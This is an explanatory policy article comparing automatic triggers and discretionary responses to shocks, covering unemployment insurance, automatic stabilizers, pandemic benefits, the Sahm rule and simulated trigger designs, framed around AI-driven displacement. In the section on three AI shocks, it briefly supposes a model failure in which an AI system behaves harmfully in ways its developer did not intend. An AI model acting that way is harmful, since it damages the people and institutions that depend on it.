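# Automatic or discretionary: how governments should respond to fast shocks from AI

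## What makes a crisis response automatic or discretionary?

A crisis response is automatic when a law already in force fixes both what the government will do and the condition that triggers it. It is discretionary when legislators or officials choose and shape the measure after the shock has begun. Economists have argued about the two approaches for generations, mostly over recessions and the money supply. Governments face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI), which could cause sudden job losses, contribute to a large cyber incident, or itself fail dangerously.

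### Four points on a scale

Most real measures lie between fully automatic and fully discretionary. *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988) describes a continuum that runs from a central bank with wide powers and no instruction except to promote economic well-being to one under orders to buy government securities every week at a fixed rate. Crisis measures vary in much the same way, and four points on the scale cover most of them.

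A *built-in stabilizer* is at the automatic end of the range. A worker whose pay falls owes less income tax, without any official having to notice the downturn. Where employers withhold tax from wages, the worker gets the relief in the next pay packet. Regular unemployment benefits work in a similar way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, the programme's spending rises and its tax revenue falls in a recession, which puts money into the economy as earnings drop.

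A *triggered programme* starts only when a measured condition, the trigger, is met. The standard American example is Extended Benefits, created in 1970, which lengthens unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. Extended Benefits add up to 13 weeks, and some states have chosen to pay up to 20, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits*. The basic trigger, as described by the Hawaii Department of Labor, uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of covered workers claiming regular benefits. A state must pay once that rate is at least 5% over the previous 13 weeks and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years. The second condition means that a state stuck at 6% for three years would not qualify. *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers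 from the Great Recession* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025) cites the economist Olivier Blanchard's term for such measures, "quasi-automatic", because they start only when an observable number changes, whereas income tax adjusts continuously to each person's circumstances.

With a *standing authority*, legislators enact the power and the budget in advance but let an official decide whether to activate them. American disaster aid works this way, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide *How a Disaster Gets Declared* explains. State and federal staff normally inspect the damage together. The governor then has 30 days from the incident to request a declaration, and the decision is "solely at the discretion" of the President. FEMA compares the estimated cost per resident with a set amount, but uses it as an indicator rather than a trigger, so the President can refuse a request even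 when the cost exceeds that amount.

*New crisis legislation* is at the discretionary end. After a severe recession began in the United States in 2007, Congress created a temporary programme called Emergency Unemployment Compensation, which ran from July 2008 to December 2013. American unemployment insurance contains all four types, because a disaster declaration can also make a separate benefit available to people who do not qualify for the regular one.

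Governments make political choices at every point on the scale, but at different times. Someone had to choose the 5% threshold in the Extended Benefits trigger without knowing what the next recession would look like.

### Where the time goes

Three lags can delay a response. The *recognition lag* is the time it takes to notice a shock, the *decision lag* is the time it takes to settle on a response, and the *delivery lag* is the time it takes to get that response to those who need it. OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy* calls the second and third the "legislative" and "implementation" lags.

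The threefold split goes back to Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, though he divided the lags differently. His middle lag ran from recognition to action, so it covered both deciding and administering. His last lag ran from the action to its effects on spending and production, and he thought legal or administrative reform could do little about it. That economic lag is in addition to the three in the table.

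| Type of response | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Delivery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in stabilizer | None | None | Very short if employers withhold the tax |
| Triggered programme | Remains, while statistics accumulate and cross the threshold | None once the law is in force | Remains |
| Standing authority | Remains, unless the official can act on a forecast | Shorter, since one official decides instead of a legislature | Shorter, since the budget and procedures already exist |
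| New crisis legislation | Remains | Longest | Longest, especially if the programme needs new systems |

A trigger therefore removes the decision lag and leaves the other two in place. The Extended Benefits formula covers the previous 13 weeks, so a sudden jump in claims takes time to move it. Dynan and Elmendorf simulated a faster design, in which the government sends payments to households once the unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its level three months earlier. If that happens in March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure at the start of April and the payments go out by the start of May. Even with no time spent on deliberation, the payments arrive about two months after the damage showed.

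Delivery can take longer than that. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) noted in a framework for economic policy that many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. Claims during the COVID-19 pandemic overwhelmed those systems, and states took months to implement emergency extensions. Automatically triggered extensions would have faced the same delays if they had relied on the same systems.

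A standing authority still involves some decision lag, and its length depends on who holds the power. An Associated Press analysis of decades of disaster requests found that presidents took less than two weeks on average to grant one in the 1990s and early 2000s, and about three weeks in the past decade (PBS, *Presidents are taking longer to approve disaster aid, AP analysis finds*). By July 2026 the average in Donald Trump's current term had reached a month and a half, according to a later round of the analysis (Fortune, 2026). The count starts when the request arrives, by which time officials may have spent several weeks inspecting the damage. The same analysis found a wider partisan divide in disaster declarations under Trump than under any other president, which is a risk of leaving the decision to one person.

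People can act before the data move, while a statistical trigger has to wait for them. A governor may request an emergency declaration while a hurricane is still approaching. Friedman conceded that good forecasting could make the recognition lag of a discretionary policy negative, but he dismissed the idea because economic forecasters had such a poor record. Weather forecasters do better, and some economic shocks are easy to foresee. In March 2020 it was obvious that much of the economy was about to shut, well before official figures showed it, and Congress acted sooner than Dynan and Elmendorf's trigger would have.

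### False alarms and missed alarms

A *false alarm* occurs when a trigger fires without a shock that warrants the response, and a *missed alarm* occurs when there is such a shock but the trigger doesn't fire. Tightening the condition to prevent false alarms generally leads to more missed or late alarms, because early economic data are noisy and a short dip looks much like the start of a recession.

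Two proposals that Dynan and Elmendorf compare show the tradeoff between avoiding unnecessary stimulus and starting it quickly. In 2007 the economist Martin Feldstein suggested that fiscal stimulus should begin when payroll employment had fallen over three months. Elmendorf and Jason Furman then tried a stricter version, which required the three-month change to be negative for three months in a row. On past data, the stricter version avoided some very brief and pointless bursts of stimulus, but it also started later in real recessions.

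An automatic trigger can miss a crisis because of the statistic it uses as well as the threshold it sets. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*, by Bell, Hedin and colleagues, traces one such failure to an unemployment measure that leaves out people already on extended benefits, so the programme can switch off when they need it most.

How much each error matters depends on what the trigger sets off. A few weeks of unnecessary benefits cost money, and the government can stop paying. Cutting a hospital network off from the internet because of a false alarm might do as much harm as the attack it was meant to contain. Officials with full discretion also overreact and miss things, but they can examine the particular case before acting.

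### Rules and discretion in economic theory

Friedman argued for automatic measures because governments notice downturns late and act later still, so their efforts may arrive during the recovery and make the swings worse. Fischer observed a logical gap in this argument. If a rule works well, a government with discretion can follow it and keep the option of departing from it.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, made an argument for rules that holds even when policymakers know exactly what their actions will do and when. Their simplest example is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. Once the houses exist, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Each official decision is sensible when it is made, but the result is worse than if the government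 had bound itself not to help or had banned the building.

The mathematics is short. Let *S* be society's well-being over two periods, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each, and *π*₁ and *π*₂ the policy in each. People look ahead, so their first choice depends on both policies: *x*₁ = *X*₁(*π*₁, *π*₂). Their second choice, *x*₂ = *X*₂(*x*₁, *π*₁, *π*₂), also depends on what they did before. A government with discretion picks *π*₂ when *x*₁ is already history, and so ignores any effect on it. A government planning from the start would include one more term in its calculation:

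(∂*X*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign measures how much the expected later policy changes people's earlier behaviour. The bracket measures how much that behaviour matters to society. Unless one of them is zero, choosing the best action at each moment does not give the best outcome overall. Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to a central bank that tries to lower unemployment with surprise inflation. People come to expect the inflation, and the country ends up with higher prices and no extra jobs.

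This is an argument for commitment, but not necessarily for automatic relief, because a trigger that released money for levees as soon as enough houses stood on the flood plain would encourage building. Similarly, a company that could count on automatic compensation after a cyberattack would have less reason to pay for its own defences. Expectations can also favour automatic aid. Feldstein argued that households and businesses would be more confident if they knew that a slump would bring immediate stimulus, and Dynan and Elmendorf add that firms might then lay off fewer workers. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the people who receive the aid could have prevented the loss.

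The classic reply is that nobody can write a rule for an event they have not imagined. Fischer modeled a disturbance that strikes after workers and firms have set wages and that no rule could have described beforehand. A central bank with discretion can reduce the harm, but the public expects it to inflate, so inflation is always somewhat too high. A bank that must hold the money supply constant avoids the excess inflation but cannot offset the disturbance. Neither arrangement is better in every case, but discretion looks better when unforeseeable disturbances are larger and when policymakers care about their reputation for keeping promises.

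Britain had faced this problem much earlier. Fischer recounts that the Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. In several later crises the Bank broke the limit to lend freely, and Parliament usually excused it afterwards. Kydland and Prescott themselves allowed for such cases when they suggested making policy rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". The AI shocks that worry governments are emergencies almost by definition, so they would fall under that exception.

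### Three AI shocks on different clocks

Because AI is new, there is little history on which to base a rule, which favours discretion. But speed often favours an automatic response, and the three shocks differ greatly in speed.

*Displacement*, the loss of a job because AI or another technology now does the work, is the slowest kind of shock and would probably spread over months or years as employers adopt new systems. A cyber incident that disables payments or hospitals might last hours, days or weeks. A dangerous model failure, in which an AI system behaves harmfully in a way its developer did not intend, could do damage within minutes. A six-week wait for a decision would be tolerable in a wave of layoffs lasting two years, but a ten-day cyber incident would end before the decision came, even if an official already had the power to declare an emergency. If a model failure unfolds within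 an hour, a phone call to a minister may take too long.

Job losses unfold slowly, and it may be hard to tell what kind of shock is under way. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles down again, from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. Temporary support suits only a temporary shock, which is also what a trigger that turns benefits on and off with the unemployment rate is designed for.

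AI is advancing so quickly that Anthropic designed its June 2026 proposals for systems that already existed or would arrive within about a year, and said it could not confidently forecast even a few years out. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in late October that widespread AI-driven job loss had not yet happened and that AI-related cuts were mostly in technology. Anthropic cites American evidence of weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, an early sign of strain among the young.

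Governments therefore still have time to legislate for job losses in advance, but those laws must also pass a legislature. On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced a bill that would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. Wyden wanted the system updated "before the next economic crisis", but Democrats lacked a Senate majority, and Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass without Republican support.

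## How much do automatic stabilizers cushion a recession?

Existing taxes and benefits would offset part of any income that American workers lose to AI, whether or not Wyden's bill passes. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012), in *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis*, simulated a rise in unemployment and estimated that taxes and benefits would offset about a third of the lost income in the United States and nearly half in the European Union. It is less clear whether this cushioning also makes recessions milder.

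### How taxes and benefits absorb a loss

Income tax is the first stabilizer to respond when pay falls. Under a flat 40% tax, a worker who loses $100 of pay loses $60 of take-home pay. A progressive tax charges higher rates on higher slices of income. It cushions more than a flat tax that raises the same revenue, because lost pay comes off the top slice, which is taxed at the worker's highest rate.

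Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of the former wage of people who lose their job entirely. Means-tested benefits start once a household's income falls below a set limit. The main American examples are the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps pay for food, and Medicaid, which provides public health insurance.

Economists summarize the combined effect in a *stabilization coefficient*:

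stabilization coefficient = 1 − (change in disposable income ÷ change in market income)

Market income is what a household receives from work, business and property. Disposable income is market income minus direct taxes and social insurance contributions, plus cash benefits.

Suppose a household loses $3,000 a month in earnings. Its taxes fall by $600 and it receives $1,200 in benefits, so its disposable income falls by $1,200. The coefficient is 1 − (1,200 ÷ 3,000) = 0.6, so the system absorbs 60% of the loss, 20% through lower taxes and 40% through benefits. If the benefits run out before anyone in the household finds work, the coefficient drops to 0.2, which is why legislators often extend unemployment benefits in long recessions.

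This cushioning has a drawback, because a government that absorbs more of people's losses also takes more of what they gain by returning to work. If the worker gets the $3,000 job back, the household gains only $1,200, because it pays tax again and loses its benefits. Dolls and colleagues (2010) note in the working-paper version of their study that the coefficient is a kind of average marginal tax rate for the whole tax and benefit system.

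### The same shock in Europe and the United States

The coefficient is hard to measure in a real recession because governments change taxes and benefits during it. Dolls and colleagues therefore simulated the shock. They applied each country's pre-2008 tax and benefit rules to survey data on households in 19 EU countries and the United States, then calculated disposable incomes before and after two kinds of loss.

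In the *income shock*, every household's gross income falls by 5%. In the *unemployment shock*, layoffs reduce total income by the same 5%, but some households lose all their earnings while others lose nothing. The researchers modeled these layoffs by giving more statistical weight to unemployed people in the survey and less to employed people with similar characteristics.

| | EU | United States |
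|---|---|---|
| Income shock: share of lost income absorbed | 38% | 32% |
| Income shock: stabilization of spending | 4–22% | 6–17% |
| Unemployment shock: share of lost income absorbed | 47% | 34% |
| Unemployment shock: stabilization of spending | 13–30% | 7–20% |

When everyone loses a little income, automatic stabilizers cushion the loss by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. American income taxes, federal and state together, absorb more of it than income taxes in the EU do on average. The difference between the two is larger when some people lose their jobs, because benefits absorb 19% of that shock in the EU and only 7% in the United States. Layoffs caused by AI would resemble the unemployment shock much more than a uniform pay cut.

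The share of the unemployment shock absorbed also varies widely within Europe, from 23% in Estonia to 82% in Denmark. Simulations that apply each country's rules to every other country's population show that this variation comes far more from differences in rules than from differences in population.

These figures are probably too high, because the simulations assume that everyone entitled to a benefit receives it. The simulations also don't account for delays, so a payment that arrives three months late counts as much as one that arrives on time. However, the American figures leave out Extended Benefits, which would raise them slightly.

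The spending figures are lower than the income figures because Dolls and colleagues assumed that only households short of cash change their spending when their income changes. A family with savings can keep buying groceries after a layoff, so a tax cut for that family adds nothing to demand. The ranges are wide because there is no agreed way to tell which households are short of cash. For Hungary, the estimate under the income shock is 46% if households count as short of cash when they have less than two months' income in financial wealth, and about 4% if they count when they don't own a home.

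Automatic stabilizers work only as long as legislators leave them in place. In *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues later accounted for policy changes during the crisis and found that the share of income shocks that taxes and benefits absorbed in the eurozone fell from 48% in 2008 to 24% in 2011. In some of the worst-hit countries, policy changes went so far that taxes and benefits made people's losses larger in some years.

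People in countries with weak stabilizers also cannot count on their governments to compensate. The earlier study found almost no relationship between the coefficients and the stimulus programmes of 2009 and 2010. Because it covered only 20 countries, this is weak evidence that governments do not use discretion to fill the gaps in their automatic protection.

### The effect on the US budget

In a recession, automatic stabilizers increase the government's deficit. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, calculates their effect on taxes from the gap between actual output and *potential GDP*, the most that the economy can sustainably produce. It calculates their effect on spending for unemployment insurance, Medicaid and SNAP from the gap between the actual unemployment rate and the rate that would result from normal job turnover and mismatched skills.

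CBO's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* (2024) finds that the stabilizers added an average of 0.4% of potential GDP a year to federal deficits from 1974 to 2023, mainly because of seven recessions. In fiscal year 2024, when the economy was running above its sustainable level, they reduced the deficit by an estimated $124 billion, also 0.4% of potential GDP. CBO projected that they would reduce deficits until 2027, increase them slightly after that, and have almost no net effect over 2024–2034.

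Automatic stabilizers add more to the deficit in a slump than their long-run average. CBO (2016) found that, one year after the start of each of the seven recessions that began between 1969 and 2007, stabilizers added between 0.5% and 1.9% of potential GDP to the deficit. After two years, they added between 1.0% and 2.6%. In the recession that began in late 2007, the contribution rose from 1.2% after one year to 2.1% after two.

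The 2024 estimate also shows an advantage of measures that need no forecast. A year earlier, CBO had projected a weak 2024 in which the stabilizers would add $290 billion to the deficit. Instead, the economy was strong, so tax revenue rose and benefit spending fell. If Congress had passed a stimulus based on that forecast, it would have had to cancel the stimulus or let it add demand to an economy already producing above its potential.

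Budget figures measure how much money the government put into the economy or took out of it. To find out how much worse a recession would have been otherwise, economists need a model of the whole economy.

### Steadier incomes without steadier output

Automatic stabilizers offer two benefits that people often confuse. They provide *insurance*, so a laid-off engineer who receives unemployment benefits can still pay the rent. They also provide *demand management* by limiting the fall in total spending, so businesses lay off fewer people. A waiter, for example, might keep his job because the engineer still eats out.

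McKay and Reis (2015), in *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, examined both with a simulated American economy. Wealthy households own the firms and can insure themselves against any personal misfortune. The other 80% of households can lose their jobs and end up on safety-net benefits, and many of them have almost no savings. Firms change their prices only occasionally, so a drop in spending reduces output. A central bank sets interest rates, and the government collects taxes and pays benefits. The model leaves out public pensions and health programmes, including Medicaid.

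Stabilizers can affect output in this economy through four channels:

- They steady disposable income and therefore spending, which is the textbook argument.
- They can change how much people gain from working or investing in a recession compared with a boom.
- They move money between people who would spend different shares of it.
- They make people feel safer, so that people save less and have less to fall back on when a recession comes.

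McKay and Reis then cut the stabilizers in their model. They replaced the progressive income tax with a flat one, reduced other taxes by a tenth, and cut unemployment and safety-net benefits by 80%. The variance of output, a measure of how widely it swings, fell by about 2%, which means the existing stabilizers had made output slightly less steady.

The stabilizers have little effect in the model mainly because its central bank adjusts interest rates strongly enough to keep total spending close to the right level. They also partly offset one another. Cutting benefits alone raised the variance of output by 6%, so benefits do steady output, but lowering the flat-rate taxes reduced the variance by 1%. In the main version of the model, the government also responds to deficits by later cutting its own purchases to reduce its debt, which makes output less steady.

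The stabilizers matter much more when the central bank can't or won't do enough to steady the economy. In McKay and Reis's model, removing them raised the variance of output by 14% when the central bank responded only weakly to inflation. McKay and Reis also simulated a slump in which interest rates had fallen to zero and could go no lower. Output fell by 4% with the stabilizers and by about 5% without them. Among the less wealthy 80%, consumption fell by nearly 10% with them and 15% without. They had to leave out investment to solve this version of the model, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

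The insurance that stabilizers provide was valuable whatever the central bank did. Removing the stabilizers hurt the less wealthy 80% as much as losing 15% of their consumption, on average, while the wealthiest 20% benefited as much as if their consumption had risen by about 14%. Counting everyone equally, the loss was 8%. The stabilizers reduced the harm from a slump with interest rates at zero by only 0.6% of consumption. Part of the 8% comes from redistribution from rich to poor, so someone who objects to redistribution would put the benefit below 8%. Even so, the case for stabilizers in this model rests far more on protecting households than on smoothing the business cycle.

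### How generous should benefits be?

In *Optimal Automatic Stabilizers*, McKay and Reis (2021) concluded that recessions matter for how much unemployment insurance should pay, using a model in which benefits can affect unemployment. In their earlier model, the risk of losing a job rose in recessions regardless of benefits. In the later one, workers who fear a layoff save more and spend less, so firms hire fewer people, which gives workers more reason to fear unemployment. Benefits weaken this loop by reducing workers' need to save.

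In the study, the best *replacement rate*, the share of lost pay that benefits replace, for a household in which one of two earners loses a job was 35% without recessions and 56% with them. The rate stays the same in good times and bad, so the result supports generous regular benefits, whether or not a recession triggers extra ones. Recessions made almost no difference to the best degree of tax progressivity, because the stabilizing effect of progressive taxes was small compared with the harm from weaker incentives.

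Much of the extra generosity again depends on the central bank. When McKay and Reis assumed a more aggressive central bank, the best replacement rate fell back to about 37%, by the same conversion. Output in their model also swings about twice as much as in American data, although the swings in unemployment match. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the 56% figure, and a legislature shouldn't simply write that number into law.

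### When jobs disappear while output rises

In an ordinary recession, households need insurance at the same time as the economy needs more spending. With AI, households could need insurance even when the economy doesn't need more spending. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 customer-service workers with an AI system and serves more customers than before. Output rises, but the workers lose their wages. They pay less tax and can claim benefits, just like the household that lost $3,000 a month, because taxes and benefits depend on their own jobs and incomes, not on GDP.

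Demand management is useful only if total spending falls short of what the economy can produce. That could happen even while output rises, because AI would also raise potential GDP. If spending keeps up with the new capacity, there is no general slump, and extra stimulus would push up prices or lead the central bank to raise interest rates to offset it. The stabilizers might take money out of the economy overall, as they did in 2024, if tax revenue from higher profits and salaries grew by more than benefit spending.

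Spending could also fall short while total income rises, depending on who gains. In the 2015 model, low-skilled households on safety-net benefits spend about 48 cents of an extra dollar, and high-skilled workers about 3 cents. If the first group lost $30 billion to AI and the second gained $50 billion, total income would rise by $20 billion, but consumer spending would fall by about $13 billion at those rates. Benefits for the people who lost income would then both insure them and support demand. This example leaves out business investment, which an AI boom could increase by more than enough to fill the gap.

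The official US forecast is milder than either of these. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI, and unemployment to be 4.6% in 2026 and 4.2% in 2032.

Even the insurance is incomplete in an AI shock. It ends when the benefits do, which is a bigger problem if the old jobs never return. It also protects only income that people already had. A graduate who can't find a first job because employers have automated entry-level work has lost no wages, so the stabilization coefficient includes no loss for them. In the United States, someone with no work history also generally can't claim unemployment insurance.

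## Would automatic triggers have done better than Congress?

When regular unemployment benefits run out in a recession, American workers depend mostly on Congress for more. Congress has created temporary programmes nine times since the 1950s, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Three economists compared its extensions from 2001 to 2015 with 18 automatic designs. They found that Congress was better at getting money to weak labour markets, at a similar cost. But Congress also let benefits lapse several times, and the comparison doesn't cover the pandemic.

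### The pandemic response

Congress can move quickly in an obvious emergency. It enacted the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, two weeks after the federal emergency declaration. New claims for unemployment benefits quickly rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. The act gave every recipient an extra $600 a week until late July and extended benefits by 13 weeks. It also covered self-employed people, whom the regular programme generally leaves out.

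Congress chose a flat $600 a week because state computer systems could not quickly handle anything more precise. Republican senators wanted to cap benefits at each worker's former pay, but states said they would need six to eight months to set that up, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). Added to the average state benefit, $600 was enough to replace the average worker's wage, but lower earners got a larger share of their former pay than higher earners. In a state that replaces half of former pay, someone who had earned $500 a week would get $250 plus $600, or 170% of the old wage, while someone who had earned $1,600 would get $800 plus $600, or about 88%. The committee cited an estimate that 68% of eligible unemployed workers would receive more than they had lost.

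The same systems made many people wait. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs* reports that in 2017 nearly four in five state agencies rated their technology as "barely functional" or in need of improvement. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, Navarrete (2026) compared states whose benefit systems still ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, with the 22 that had replaced it. Between mid-March and the end of 2020, card spending fell 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The share of claims that took over 70 days also rose 2.1 points more in those states. Navarrete estimates that the country lost at least $40 billion of output as a result.

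The spending estimate is less certain than the evidence of delays. COBOL states were more likely to be Democratic and cautious about the virus, so people there might have spent less anyway. Navarrete adjusts for each state's Republican vote in 2016, but this may not remove the whole difference. Before the pandemic, however, COBOL states had a smaller share of very late claims than other states, which suggests their systems failed under the strain.

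With an automatic supplement, legislators could have given states years to prepare the software, whereas in March 2020 Congress had to pick something states could do within weeks.

Speed also made theft easier. The Government Accountability Office (2023), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11–15% of the total. States reported recovering only about $6.8 billion of overpayments of all kinds. Evermore recounts that criminal gangs began filing fake claims in May 2020 and that some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block them. A programme designed and tested beforehand might have lost less, but nobody knows how much.

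The delays in Congress came later in the year. The $600 payments ended in July while the parties argued over a replacement, and no new supplement passed until 27 December. In August President Trump used a standing authority, the federal disaster law, to create a temporary payment called Lost Wages Assistance. Fewer than half the states had it running when the money ran out on 5 September, according to Evermore. When the programmes lapsed at the end of December, Congress renewed them within days, but Bell and colleagues note that about 185,000 Californians lost benefits early and could not claim again until March 2021.

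### Too slow in 2008, too much in 2021?

Congress took longer in the recession that began in December 2007, when the danger was less obvious. Its emergency extension of unemployment benefits began in July 2008, seven months into the recession. A $25 increase in weekly benefits followed in February 2009, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*. An automatic rule could have started the extension even later than July, because national unemployment did not cross 6.5%, one of the thresholds in Extended Benefits, until October 2008.

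The American Rescue Plan Act, enacted on 11 March 2021, kept the pandemic unemployment programmes going until early September, with a supplement of $300 a week. It set a fixed end date, whatever happened to unemployment. Critics argue that the package as a whole put too much money into an economy that was already recovering, and so added to the highest inflation in 40 years. Evermore credits the pandemic programmes with keeping the recession short.

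These positions partly concern different months. Gorn and Trigari estimate in *Assessing the Stabilizing Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* that longer and higher benefits together lowered unemployment by as much as 1.12 percentage points during the pandemic. This is the peak effect, so it is little help in judging whether the last few months of payments were worth the money. Most Republican-led states decided they weren't and left the federal programmes in mid-2021.

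A trigger would not necessarily have ended benefits sooner than Congress did, because that depends on the condition that switches it off. *Automatic Stimulus* (2022), from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, examined an earlier plan by Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet that tied federal benefits to unemployment rates. The plan would have continued those benefits well beyond September 2021. A separate part of the plan matched benefits to former earnings during a health emergency, and 1.2 million people would still have qualified for those payments in December 2022.

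### Why Extended Benefits rarely start

The United States already has an automatic extension, but as of July 2026 no state had paid Extended Benefits for any week of unemployment since April 2022. The Congressional Research Service sets out the conditions:

| Measure | Condition | Extra weeks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate | At least 5%, and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 | Every state |
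| Insured unemployment rate | At least 6% | Up to 13 | States that choose it |
| Total unemployment rate | At least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 | States that choose it |
| Total unemployment rate | At least 8%, with the same 110% test | Up to 20 | States that choose the total rate |

The total rate comes from a household survey and, unlike the insured rate, includes jobless people who don't claim benefits, so it is usually higher. A state that relies on the insured rate alone can have high unemployment before the extension starts. Bell and colleagues report that only 10 states used the total rate before the pandemic. Cost is a likely reason, because states normally pay half. When the federal government temporarily paid the full cost, 13 states adopted the total-rate trigger for only as long as the federal money lasted.

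The comparison with previous years can also switch the extension off during long periods of high unemployment, when people are most likely to have used up their regular benefits. For most of the Great Recession period, the rules allowed a comparison with three earlier years instead of two. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, recommend abolishing the comparison.

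Since 1980 the insured rate has also excluded people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension. In Minnesota the rate fell to 4.80% in late 2020, just under the 5% threshold, so the extension ended. Bell and colleagues calculate that 7.41% of the state's labour force was still claiming benefits, including people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans collected Extended Benefits in the final week. The programme has no phase-out, so payments stop for everyone at once, however many weeks of benefits they have left.

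Even when the extension starts, it may be short. The basic version adds 13 weeks or half the state's regular maximum, whichever is less, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, also from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. North Carolina pays regular benefits for up to 12 weeks, so the extension would add only six.

The Extended Benefits trigger can activate in an extreme shock, and in 2020 it did so in every state except South Dakota. The Department of Labor announced Minnesota's Extended Benefits period on 3 May, more than five weeks after the CARES Act became law.

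### A recession signal without a recession

Economists who want faster triggers often turn to the *Sahm rule*, which responds to a rise in unemployment instead of a high level. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a way to start direct payments to households. If *ū*ₜ is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months, the rule signals a recession when

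*ū*ₜ − min(*ū*ₜ₋₁, …, *ū*ₜ₋₁₂) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

If the lowest three-month average unemployment rate of the past year was 3.6%, the signal would come at 4.1%, long before a state reached the 6.5% in the Extended Benefits formula. Sahm argues that even a modest rise in unemployment can start to snowball, and that recessions begin when unemployment is low as well as when it is high.

In 2024 the rule gave a false alarm. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which the St. Louis Fed records using the data available at the time, rose from 0.43 in June to 0.53 in July, but no recession followed. Fortune (2025) partly credits the Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts. If so, the labour market may really have been weakening in July. Either way, a programme tied to the rule would have paid out. The indicator came close to triggering the rule again in November 2025, at 0.43.

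The rule stood at 0.00 on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026). It stayed well below its threshold after the next day's jobs report because unemployment fell to 4.03% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the number of people looking for work is growing so slowly that an occasional monthly fall in employment is normal. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Welcome to the new zero* that the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. A trigger based on monthly employment, with a threshold from a few years ago, could therefore activate while the labor market was improving.

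The half-point threshold doesn't suit every country either. Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.75 points for Australia, following the Australian central bank. Under that threshold, a surprise jump in unemployment in November did not count as a recession signal.

### Eighteen designs against Congress

*Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022) compares triggers with what Congress did by simulating the working lives of a large group of imaginary people in each state, week by week, from 1996 to 2019. In any week, a person is employed, on temporary layoff, unemployed with or without a right to benefits, or outside the labour force. The chance of moving between these situations depends on the economy and the person's history, and the totals match official statistics. The paper then applies different benefit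 rules to the years 2001–2015, which include two recessions and their aftermath.

They varied three features. The first was a set of *tiers*, which added weeks of benefits according to the level of unemployment in the state:

| Design | 5.5% unemployment | 6.5% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tier | None | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Three tiers | None | 26 weeks | 39 weeks | 52 weeks |
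| Four tiers | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 39 weeks | 52 weeks |

In addition to the tiers, an early trigger offered 0, 26 or 52 extra weeks, depending on the design, for six months after the Sahm rule fired. The designs also differed in how they ended. If unemployment drops below the threshold when a worker is six weeks into a 26-week extension, the payments stop at once under a *hard landing*, while under a *soft landing* the worker keeps some or all of the remaining 20 weeks. Three sets of tiers, three versions of the early trigger and two endings make 18 combinations.

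The early trigger used national unemployment because state figures are less reliable, a problem that anyone designing a local trigger would have to consider. A state figure could in principle catch a local slump sooner, but statisticians estimate it from less information and later revise it. When Chodorow-Reich and colleagues applied the Sahm rule to single states, unemployment often stayed flat or fell in the six months after the signal. After a national signal, it rose by at least one point in about half of the cases and never fell, and the national rule missed few of the steep rises that the state rules caught. This evidence is weaker than it seems because there were only two recessions between 1996 and 2019, so many state results depend on very few national signals. The national rule also gave a false alarm in 2024, after that period.

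The economists judged each design by coverage and targeting. Coverage is the share of weeks of long-term unemployment in which people could collect extended benefits. Targeting is how weak the labour market was when people collected them, measured by unemployment and by the number of vacancies per unemployed person. Both measures are averaged across months, weighted by the number of recipients. If 100,000 people collect benefits when there are 0.2 vacancies per unemployed person and 50,000 collect them when there are 0.8, the average is 0.4. A lower ratio means more of the money went to people who had little chance of finding a job.

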